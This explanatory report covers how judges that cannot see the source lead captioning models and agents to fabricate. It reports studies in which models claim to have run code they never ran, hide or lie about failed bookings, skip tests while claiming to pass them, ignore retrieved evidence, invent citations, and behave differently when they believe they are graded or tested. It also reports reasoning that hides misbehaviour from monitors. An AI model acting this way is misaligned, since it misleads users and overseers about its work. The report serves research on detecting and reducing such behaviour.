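*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) trains a captioning model using a judge that cannot see the image. Five multimodal models first describe each image. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can see the image, then compares their descriptions with a caption from the model being trained and writes pass-or-fail criteria for what that caption missed or got wrong. One criterion might be that the caption gives the inscription on a cake. During training, a small text-only model checks new captions against these criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a caption passes. Preparing the descriptions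 and criteria for 50,000 images cost about $628.

Replacing this text-only judge with a model about ten times larger that could see the image raised the average across seven caption measures by only 0.28 points, from 41.18 to 41.46. A text-only model could do most of the checking once the criteria named the details to look for.

By contrast, some judges that saw the image were easy to fool. Huang and colleagues also trained policies on a single score from a multimodal judge given both the image and a reference caption. The smaller policies learned to call their descriptions "absolutely correct and complete" while describing almost nothing. In one setting, such a policy's captions beat the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time. CapRL, which rewards captions that help a reader answer questions, produced some similar self-praise.

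RubiCap seemed to improve accuracy without reducing coverage. In a blind ranking by GPT-5.4, the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model had the lowest hallucination penalty of the five caption sources and matched a 72-billion-parameter model on completeness. Human annotators preferred its captions to the larger model's in 61% of comparisons, though they gave only an overall preference and didn't count false claims.

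Gemini writes the criteria once, before the reward training begins, so they target the faults in the policy's early captions. A text-only judge cannot recognise a newly invented detail that none of the criteria covers. For example, if the policy later adds candles to a cake that has none, its caption can still pass the criterion about the inscription.

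## What happens when the hidden source is the model's own actions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a captioning model, which can't change the photograph it describes, an agent creates the source it later describes. It might open 40 web pages, edit six files and run some tests, then send the user three sentences about what it did. The source is the full record of those actions and the reasoning between them. Many users never open that record, and some companies don't show them the full reasoning.

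An agent that writes its own closing message can hide an error, as the assistant in the terminal examples could, but it can also fake a confirmation, which that assistant couldn't do.

### Doing the work or saying so

An agent can make the sentence "I ran the tests and they all pass" true by running the tests and fixing whatever fails, or it can write the sentence without running them. A judge who reads only the message gives it the same score either way. Suppose that score is 0.9, and the developers deduct 0.1 for the computing time that the tests take. With β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of skipping the tests by about 2.7. If the agent runs the tests and they fail, an honest report might score 0.4. Training would then multiply the odds of the false report relative to the honest one by 148, the same factor as for the bus caption.

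Feedback on results limits this problem. A grader that runs the code will find out if it is broken, and the user eventually will too. But this protects only against false claims that lead to a visible failure, so it does much less to prevent false claims about how the agent did the work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to estimate a company's value before looking up anyone else's estimate. Only the agent's reasoning and the order of its searches show whether it did. A reward model that receives only the request and the final answer can't distinguish an independent estimate from one the agent adjusted after seeing the published figure. At best, it can reward answers that read as if the agent followed the instruction, and the easiest way for the agent to write such an answer is to claim that it did.

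Developers have a reason to hide the model's reasoning from the reward model. If the reward depends on how the reasoning looks, training may teach the model to make it look good, which would make it less useful for catching misbehaviour. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning keeps it more useful to monitors, but the reward then can't depend on whether the model followed a procedure that only the reasoning would reveal.

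### The laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reports tests on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. When asked for a random prime number, for example, it gave a number and described the program that had supposedly produced it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. Seventy-one transcripts mention a laptop outside the chat.

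Transluce found the first cases by hand. It then had another language model hold many more conversations with o3 to draw out similar claims, and used automated analysis to look for patterns in the transcripts. The tests were designed to find false claims, so the 71 transcripts don't show how often ordinary users would see one. Transluce also compared several OpenAI models and found the behaviour more common in the reasoning models than in the others.

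Transluce suggested several causes. Some could affect any language model:

- Models may invent actions because of what they learned from human text in their original training.
- They may go along with a user who assumes that they can run code.
- Human raters who can't check whether a model used a tool may reward it for saying so.
- A model that had a code tool during training may carry on as if it still had one.

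Other suggestions were specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards only a correct final answer encourages guessing, and writing out an imaginary program might help with some problems. OpenAI's systems also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how o3 had arrived at a number, o3 no longer had a record of that reasoning. Neither the policy nor the judge can see the source in that case, and the policy's honest answer is that it doesn't know.

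Transluce didn't train any models, so its tests can't separate these causes. Some of o3's false claims also don't look like attempts to please a judge. One user said o3 claimed to have spent a weekend on documents it had read in 36 seconds. Most users would prefer that it took 36 seconds, but a person given the same documents might well have reported spending a weekend on them.

### A booking that failed out of sight

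Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on multiple tasks. In one, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees only the assistant's messages, not its actions, and then gives feedback.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. They trained it with an algorithm that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated this on new conversations until user satisfaction stopped rising. Another copy of Llama played the users, who tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error.

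The assistant learned not to mention that the booking had failed. Sometimes it lied that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. And sometimes it asked for more details, as if it had never called the tool. Only the first is a fabrication, but all three keep the user from learning about the failure.

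Williams and colleagues then tried to filter the training data by having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which it judged the assistant's behaviour harmful. This could stop the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter made lying less rewarding, but admitting the error still got bad ratings, so training favoured another way of avoiding the subject.

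Users would catch some of these lies if they gave feedback later. A traveller who turns up at the airport without a ticket will know that the assistant lied, and Williams and colleagues expect that users would usually find out eventually. In the experiment, though, the conversations lasted only two turns, and the ratings came before users could find out. Even with later ratings, a user whom the assistant had persuaded to stay at home might never learn of the lie.

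In another of the study's tasks, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour only among the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, and treated everyone else properly. In the booking task, no user can see the failed call, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual minority.

The study's main weakness is that a model played the users and determined how much they disliked hearing about an error. Some real people would give a thumbs-up to an assistant that told them promptly. The study is good evidence that training will teach a model to hide failures if users penalise the news and can't check, but it doesn't show how often real users would penalise it. The result doesn't seem specific to Llama, since problematic behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

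Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning of a model trained on conversations about users' personal problems. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. More generally, when judges see an agent's narration as well as its actions, the narration can sway them.

### Broken tools and missing images

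Developers can test for false reports by creating a failure themselves, because they then know what an honest report would include. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes several such tests. It counts a reply to the user as deceptive if the reply misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive for o3 and for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

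| Test | What the model faced | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A task with an obstacle it couldn't overcome, such as missing network access | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing | Web tools that were switched off or returned errors | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | Questions about images that OpenAI had removed | 87% | 9% |

The missing-image test is the most extreme case of a policy describing a source, because the image was absent and o3 usually responded as if it were there.

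OpenAI attributes much of GPT-5's improvement to training it on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The booking assistant had the opposite incentive, since its users disliked hearing about errors. OpenAI could reward these admissions reliably because it had itself removed an image or disabled a tool that the task required, so the grader knew, without inspecting the whole record, that the model couldn't have fully completed the task.

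This method works only for failures that developers think to create, and the tests covered much the same situations as the training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%. GPT-5 may therefore have learned more about recognising broken tools and missing inputs than about recognising the limits of its knowledge.

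To estimate how common deception is, OpenAI had an automated monitor read the hidden reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. In a separate collection of deceptive and honest conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in real use than in that collection, a larger share of the real-use flags will be false alarms.

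The users in those conversations didn't see what the monitor saw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, across 13 evaluations, monitors that could read the model's reasoning were substantially better at detecting problems in the same behaviour than monitors that could see only its actions and final replies. So even an expert who studied every final reply would miss some of the misbehaviour that the reasoning reveals.

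### Results for 2026 models

The GPT-5.4 card also describes a way to look for deception before release. OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. One behaviour it looked for was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, which the company had previously found in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.5 the following month and found some kinds of deception more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Fabricated facts appeared to have increased, but OpenAI warns that its process for anonymising the conversations may cause false alarms in this category, possibly more for one model than for the other. An automated labeller that reads an altered conversation also judges without the full source.

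OpenAI again used tests with deliberate obstacles for GPT-6 Astra. A coding test counts misleading statements in the final message, including false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks, or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had four times Astra's rate. Another test gives the model a question that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on this test was ten times Astra's. In slightly updated versions of the tests, GPT-6 Sol, another model in the new family, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by even more, nearly eightfold and nearly sixteenfold respectively.

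OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products, so the rates should be higher than in ordinary use. The coding test also differs from the one used for GPT-5, so we can't multiply the improvements together to compare Astra with o3.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it had to label data. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked about its work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them. It falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

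These are large improvements, but two other findings make them harder to interpret. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days to test the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra was better at controlling what its reasoning contained. This makes reading the reasoning, which was one of the best ways to check an agent's account of its work, less reliable with this model.

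The results were less favourable in a simulation of everyday work than in the tests with broken tools. OpenAI re-ran the last step of about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and a monitor checked for several kinds of misbehaviour, from overstated success to unauthorised actions. It flagged minor problems in 13.6% of tasks with Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception was among the categories that were less common with Astra, but the totals don't show how many of the remaining flags involved false reports.

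### Evidence that an agent fetches but doesn't use

An agent can also report its actions accurately and still mislead the user about whether they affected its answer. Suppose a research agent searches for a company's revenue, retrieves five pages and gives a figure it had chosen before searching. The log will show that it searched, and the user will probably assume the figure came from the pages.

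Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. It occurs when an agent scores well by making valid tool calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They argue that search tools are more prone to this than tools that run code, whose effects are easier to observe. The usual reward for research agents is

λ × (score for correct format) + (1 − λ) × (score for the final answer),

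where λ sets the balance between the two. Neither part changes if the agent ignores the pages it retrieves and answers correctly from memory.

The researchers trained an existing design, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and more tools. After training, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns short extracts, and only 3.2% to the browser, which reads pages in depth. This suggests it hadn't learned what each tool was for, although an agent could favour one tool and still use what it found.

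A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent notices. The researchers replaced the text of some search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had received real evidence. In the example they give, it wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. They report seeing this consistently across questions, but don't give a rate.

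Their alternative builds a similar test into training. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it is relying on by number. A program checks that the cited results exist, but the agent could pass this check by citing any result on the list. So if the agent called the results helpful, the researchers replace the cited ones with unrelated text and reward the agent according to how far the probability of a "helpful" verdict falls. A drop from 90% to 30% earns a reward of 0.6, and no drop earns zero. If the agent called the results unhelpful, they insert a relevant-looking passage and reward a rise in the same probability. To limit the extra computation, they do this for only one step in each run.

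The full reward averages the citation check, the replacement test and a score for the answer. Early in training, the answer score depends mostly on whether GPT-4o-mini judges that the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent improves, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct.

The resulting agent averaged 67.4 for correctness across seven sets of questions, compared with 60.2 for DeepResearcher with the wider choice of tools. When the researchers gave the agent the word "content" instead of evidence, it marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. When they added an irrelevant tool, the agent's score on one set of biomedical questions fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the score of DeepResearcher with its original tools fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

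Higher scores don't prove that the agent's answers depend on its evidence. The new agent had also started by imitating worked examples from GPT-5, which may have raised its scores, although imitation alone produced much lower ones. The replacement test measures the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer. An agent could learn to judge the pages correctly, answer from memory and cite a page that happens to agree. GPT-4o-mini would rate that answer as well supported, because it compares the answer with the evidence and can't check whether the agent got one from the other.

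The test with the inserted passage has a different problem because it gives the highest reward when the passage changes the agent's verdict the most. Ma and colleagues had a language model write these passages to be relevant to the question but not necessarily true, so an agent that already has better information should sometimes reject them.

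## How much of the fabrication comes from the feedback?

A false claim from a trained model doesn't prove that the feedback was at fault. Wen and colleagues' policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF, and o3's invented actions have several possible causes. Such claims have at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

The policy may fabricate because it doesn't know the truth and fills the gap with something likely. This can begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, a pretrained model invents arbitrary facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should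 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A caption writer faces a similar gap when a photograph is too blurred to show the colour of a mug.

Alternatively, the grading may reward guessing. If "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, the policy loses nothing by guessing, even when the grader has the correct answer.

The third explanation is the one in the bus example: a judge who can't check a claim rewards it for sounding good.

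| Explanation | Fabrication before feedback | Fabrication when the policy knows the truth | Effect of showing the judge the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy fills gaps | Already common | Rare | None |
| Abstaining earns nothing | Rises with training | Rare | Little |
| The judge can't check | Rises with training | Rises with training | Falls |

More than one can be true at once, so the useful evidence is about how much each contributes.

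### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a policy assigns a 30% probability to the mug being blue, and no other colour is more likely. A grader who knows the colour gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for "I can't tell". Answering "blue" scores 0.3 on average, so the policy should always guess. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the policy should answer "I can't tell". To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%.

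Only a judge who knows which answers are wrong can apply this penalty. A judge who can't see the photograph can encourage caution by giving more credit to every "I can't tell", but this also rewards a policy for answering that way even when it can identify the colour.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models and training methods by their scores on such benchmarks, and so end up favouring models that guess.

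They tested this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same change raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three models' scores also rose. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which behaviour the scores reward but not how much fabrication they have caused.

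### Describing images that aren't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no source at all. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what a licence plate says or whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and sent them without any image to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, that rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

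Without being shown any images, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd, while GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle on nonexistent slides. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images, so a judge who saw only the text could not know to mark them down. Feedback from such a judge could leave the habit of describing missing images in place even if it did not create it.

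The rate also depends on the circumstances. OpenAI's earlier missing-image test, which used different questions and prompts, found a rate of only 9% for GPT-5. Asadi and colleagues found that the models noticed a missing image more often in consumer apps than through developer interfaces, although mentioning an attachment removed most of that difference.

Pretending to see can also raise a model's benchmark scores. Across six image and video benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images or video frames. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

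GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A grader who checks only the final answer would therefore score a model that openly guesses below one that describes an imaginary image. This fits the second explanation, because the grader has the correct answer and still rewards the made-up description.

To get a fairer comparison, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Removing questions that a model can guess also removes some that it could have answered by using the image, so the lower figure does not isolate how well the model interprets images.

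Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model giving an ungrounded answer may be relying on patterns in the question, or may form something like a false image internally and describe that. They detected signs of ungrounded answers in the internal activity of two open models, even when an image was present. The signs were clearest on radiology questions whose wording gave little away. But they inferred which answers were ungrounded by comparing responses with and without the image, and they leave causal tests of the two mechanisms to future work.

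### Learning to answer without looking

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way models learn from correct examples. Call the image V, the question Q and the answer A. A model that ignores the image can get within

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

of the lowest possible average loss. H measures uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is how much the image tells you once you know the question. If the answer to a yes-or-no question about an X-ray is "no" 95% of the time, the image can add at most 0.29 bits, compared with a full bit if the answers are evenly split. Training then has little reason to make the model look. The usual examples also never include a blank or mismatched image, so nothing in them teaches the model to decline.

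The researchers trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer. Before this training, models given a blank or wrong image answered as if it supported the question 45.0–88.2% of the time. Across 15 training runs, the rate fell to 2.9–18.1%. Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest to spot.

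The trained models also declined more questions about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% before training and an average of 14.8% after it, over four runs, and one run of another model declined 44.3%. The automated judge also over-counted ungrounded answers. When people checked a sample of the answers it had marked as ungrounded, they agreed with only about 60% of its verdicts, so the true rates of ungrounded answers are probably lower both before and after training.

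The best evidence that this kind of fabrication can occur without a misinformed judge comes from a follow-up experiment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on correct answers to questions paired with the right images. No judge scored the model's output, yet its rate of ungrounded answers on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Some of this increase may reflect answering style, because instructing the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%, while training with blank and wrong images cut it to 6.1%.

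Ordinary imitation can teach a model to answer as though it had seen something. Feedback could undo this, but only if the judge knows when the image is missing or wrong.

### Are fake citations a response to reward?

Citations offer another test, because a judge who doesn't look them up can't tell a real one from a convincing fake. Naboulsi (2026) asked in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* whether models invent citations because doing so scores well. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

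The main study used three families of open models, with four versions of each: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after DPO, and the final release. Each version answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine under four prompts. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works, and a third had no correct citation.

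The obscure works were meant to show whether a model fabricates citations because it can't give the right one or because training rewards fabrication. A model probably can't recall the right citation for an obscure work, and it can't produce one for a question that has none. If inability were the whole explanation, the model should behave similarly in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that if reward were responsible, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works as training progressed.

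| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabrication rises fastest for obscure works | Not supported |
| Asking for citations increases fabrication more after training than before | Supported: 34% to 74% in trained models, 9% to 1% in base models |
| A model's internal activity reveals which citations are fake | Mixed: a detector trained on general true and false statements failed, but one trained on citations worked |
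| A judge of surface features prefers trained models' answers | Supported: it preferred them in 86% of pairs |

For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. But it rose about as steeply for well-known works, and when Naboulsi added three more models, the estimate went slightly against the prediction.

Most of the increase in fabrication appeared before these models received any preference training. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after DPO and still 17 times as high at the end. However, the example answers the models imitated during supervised fine-tuning could have contained habits that feedback had rewarded elsewhere. Part of the increase also comes from models learning to give citations at all. Base models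 cite very little, and only 5% of the answers from one of them contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final version.

The effect of the prompt is harder to attribute to differences between models, because each model's weights stayed the same. About 45% of the trained models' answers contained fabrications when the prompt asked for a long answer and didn't mention citations, compared with 74% when it asked for citations. However, the one base model among the three later additions behaved like the trained models, so base models don't always become more careful when asked for sources. A model that has only learned to follow instructions would also try to supply citations when asked, whether or not it could recall any.

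The judge of surface features preferred answers with more citations. When two answers had the same number, its preference almost disappeared. Voters in Search Arena behaved similarly, rewarding irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones. But Naboulsi built this judge for the study, so its choices don't show what developers rewarded when they trained the models.

The automated citation check was right about 72% of the time, after weighting, on 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, and it tended to mistake real citations for fake ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

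### When the policy knows the answer

Ignorance is a poor explanation when a policy makes a false claim about something it has just read. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this case in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The assistant could see some or all of a product's features, while the user could see only the price and asked about a particular feature. The paper compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

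For each scenario, they took the cheapest product and varied the assistant's data about the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with a final column calculated from the other two.

| What the assistant's data said | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in the odds of that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6-fold |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21-fold |
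| The product doesn't have it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16-fold |

The bottom row is the most informative because neither of the first two explanations predicts a rise there. The assistant had the correct information, so it didn't need to guess, and a grader with the same information would have marked the claim wrong.

The pattern also roughly fits the formula for a judge who can't see the source, in which training multiplies the odds of a pleasing claim by the same factor whatever the truth is. The three factors here aren't equal, but all are well above one. If the feedback had depended on accuracy, the last factor should have been below one.

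The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training weakened the link between those beliefs and what it told the user. The model seems to have kept much of its information about the products but become less likely to report it.

This is the strongest evidence here that feedback can create false claims about a source the policy has seen. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's lack of access, because there was no comparison group of users who could read the specification. The training rewarded satisfaction, and some users might be disappointed to hear that a cheap product lacks a feature even if they could check the specification.

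### When behaviour depends on the grader

The explanation so far does not require the policy to have any idea of who is judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigates whether training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader wants.

The experiment used several versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Two copies of each version were trained on invented articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded code in style A, while the developers or users wanted style B. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy used style A than the second copy did. If the first used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. Models that followed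 the developers or users instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The researchers also checked the method on models that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. One of these models had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

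They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This mattered much less for the early version. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

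The study covers one run and doesn't vary what the grader can see, so it can't show how much of the fabrication comes from the grader being unable to see the source. But it does raise a problem with trying to fix this by giving judges more access during training. A policy that has learned to satisfy its grader might describe photographs accurately when the context suggests someone will check, and less accurately otherwise.

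### The missing experiment

These studies show that models can learn to fabricate by imitating correct answers, even without feedback from a judge who lacks the source. They also show that training for user satisfaction can greatly increase false claims about information the policy was given. None of them measures how much of that increase would disappear if the judge had the same information as the policy.

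Three experiments described earlier came close to answering this question, but Chandna and colleagues changed the policy's access as well as the reward model's, Lu and colleagues left the judge a reference caption, and Huang and colleagues gave the image only to a much larger judge.

A direct test would train two copies of the same policy on the same photographs, with the same multimodal judge, instructions, scoring scale and penalty for drift. The judge would see the photograph when scoring one copy's captions and only the text when scoring the other's. People who had no part in the training would then check both copies' captions against new photographs, counting omissions as well as false claims.

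Suppose 10% of the claims were false before training, 30% after training with the judge who saw only text, and 15% after training with the judge who saw the photographs. Then 15 points of the 20-point rise would come from the judge not seeing the photographs, and the other 5 from something else in the training. The original 10% would predate the feedback, although a better judge might still have reduced it.

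Two additions would help separate the explanations. Before training, the researchers could use multiple-choice questions to test which details of each photograph the policy can recognise. If the copy trained by the text-only judge got worse mainly on details the policy couldn't recognise, it would mostly be guessing. If it also got worse on details the policy could recognise, the feedback would have taught it to misreport what it saw. The researchers could also repeat both training runs with more credit for "I can't tell" to see how much that reduces the guessing.

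Finally, they could tell each trained policy whether a judge would compare its next caption with the photograph. If the policy trained by the judge who saw the photographs became less accurate when told there would be no comparison, its accuracy during training would be a poor guide to how accurately it describes a kitchen counter to someone who can't see it.

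## How much does it help to show the judge part of the source?

Checking every description against its source may cost too much, but developers can often check some of the descriptions, or check them against part of the source. They can have people compare a sample of descriptions with their sources, make the policy quote the passages it relies on, or delay feedback until events show whether a description was right.

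### How often to check

Random checks can discourage fabrication even if most descriptions go unchecked. Suppose a false claim scores g points more than an honest description when nobody checks it, and L points less when somebody does. If auditors check a share p of all descriptions, making the false claim changes the average score by

(1 − p) × g − p × L.

This is negative, and honesty therefore pays, when p is greater than g/(g + L).

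In the bus example, the judge without the photograph gave the false caption 0.9 and the vague one 0.4, so g is 0.5. If a caught fabrication scores 2 points less than the vague caption, auditors have to check more than 20% of captions. If they only lower its score to the 0.1 that a judge with the photograph would have given, L is 0.3 and they have to check more than 62.5%. If auditors recognise only half of the false captions they check, the thresholds double to 40% and 125%, so in the second case even checking every caption wouldn't be enough.

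Audits can influence the policy even if it has no information about them or how often they happen, because training averages the scores of many captions. With β at 0.1 and a 2-point penalty, training would still multiply the odds of the false bus caption by about 12 if auditors checked 10% of captions. Checking 20% would leave the odds unchanged, and checking 30% would divide them by about 12. This assumes that the policy can't predict which captions the auditors will check. If it can, it may learn to be accurate only on those.

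Economists have studied this problem under the name *costly state verification*. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers people whose fortunes others can observe only by paying to verify them. It makes sense to verify mainly the reports a liar would want to make. For example, a borrower gains by claiming a bad year, so a lender can save money by inspecting only the accounts of borrowers who say they can't repay. Townsend also shows that verifying at random can work better than following a fixed rule.

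For captions, this suggests auditing mainly the specific, impressive claims, since the AI gains little from falsely writing "a street in a town". But some audits have to start from the photograph, because checking only what the caption says would miss omissions like the smoking pan.

### When audits only train the reward model

The calculation assumes that an audit changes the score of the caption the auditor checked. Developers might instead use the audit results to train a reward model, which then scores all the other captions. If the reward model isn't given the photographs, it can learn only how often bus captions are false, not which ones, so it penalises true and false bus captions alike.

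Suppose developers audit the policy that trained without the photographs and find that only 16% of its bus captions are true. A true bus caption should score 0.9 and a false one 0.1, so the reward model learns to give every bus caption the average, a little over 0.2. That is less than the 0.4 it still gives the vague caption. If the developers retrain the original policy with these scores, it will mostly stop mentioning buses, even when the photograph shows one.

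They could keep auditing and updating the reward model as the policy changes. In this example, the bus caption's score can settle at about 0.59, where it matches the policy's accuracy. The table compares these approaches, all with β at 0.1.

| How developers use audits | Bus caption when the bus is there | Bus caption when it isn't | Share of bus captions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 99% | 60% | 16% |
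| Correct the reward model once | 15% | 0.2% | 90% |
| Keep correcting the reward model | 87% | 6% | 61% |
| Score the audited captions directly (30% checked, 2-point penalty) | 99% | 0.08% | Over 99% |

A single correction makes the captions more reliable by making them vague. Repeated correction brings back most of the true mentions, but also so many false ones that bus captions end up less reliable than before training, when 85% were true. Only the direct method lets training affect mentions of real and invented buses differently.

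The direct method takes a lot of human work, because people have to check captions throughout training. The alternative is to give the reward model the source, or a good stand-in such as the human captions that the LLaVA researchers gave theirs. The reward model could then learn from the audited examples how to compare a caption with a photograph, and do the same for captions that nobody has audited.

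### Mixing cheap and expensive judgements

If the model in training can see the source, a few careful judgements may help a lot. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between accurate labels and cheap, unreliable ones. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for an accurate label and 10 cents for a cheap one, which came from a small language model. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. Every task required choosing between two answers, such as whether a proposed answer to a reading-comprehension question was right or wrong.

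These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

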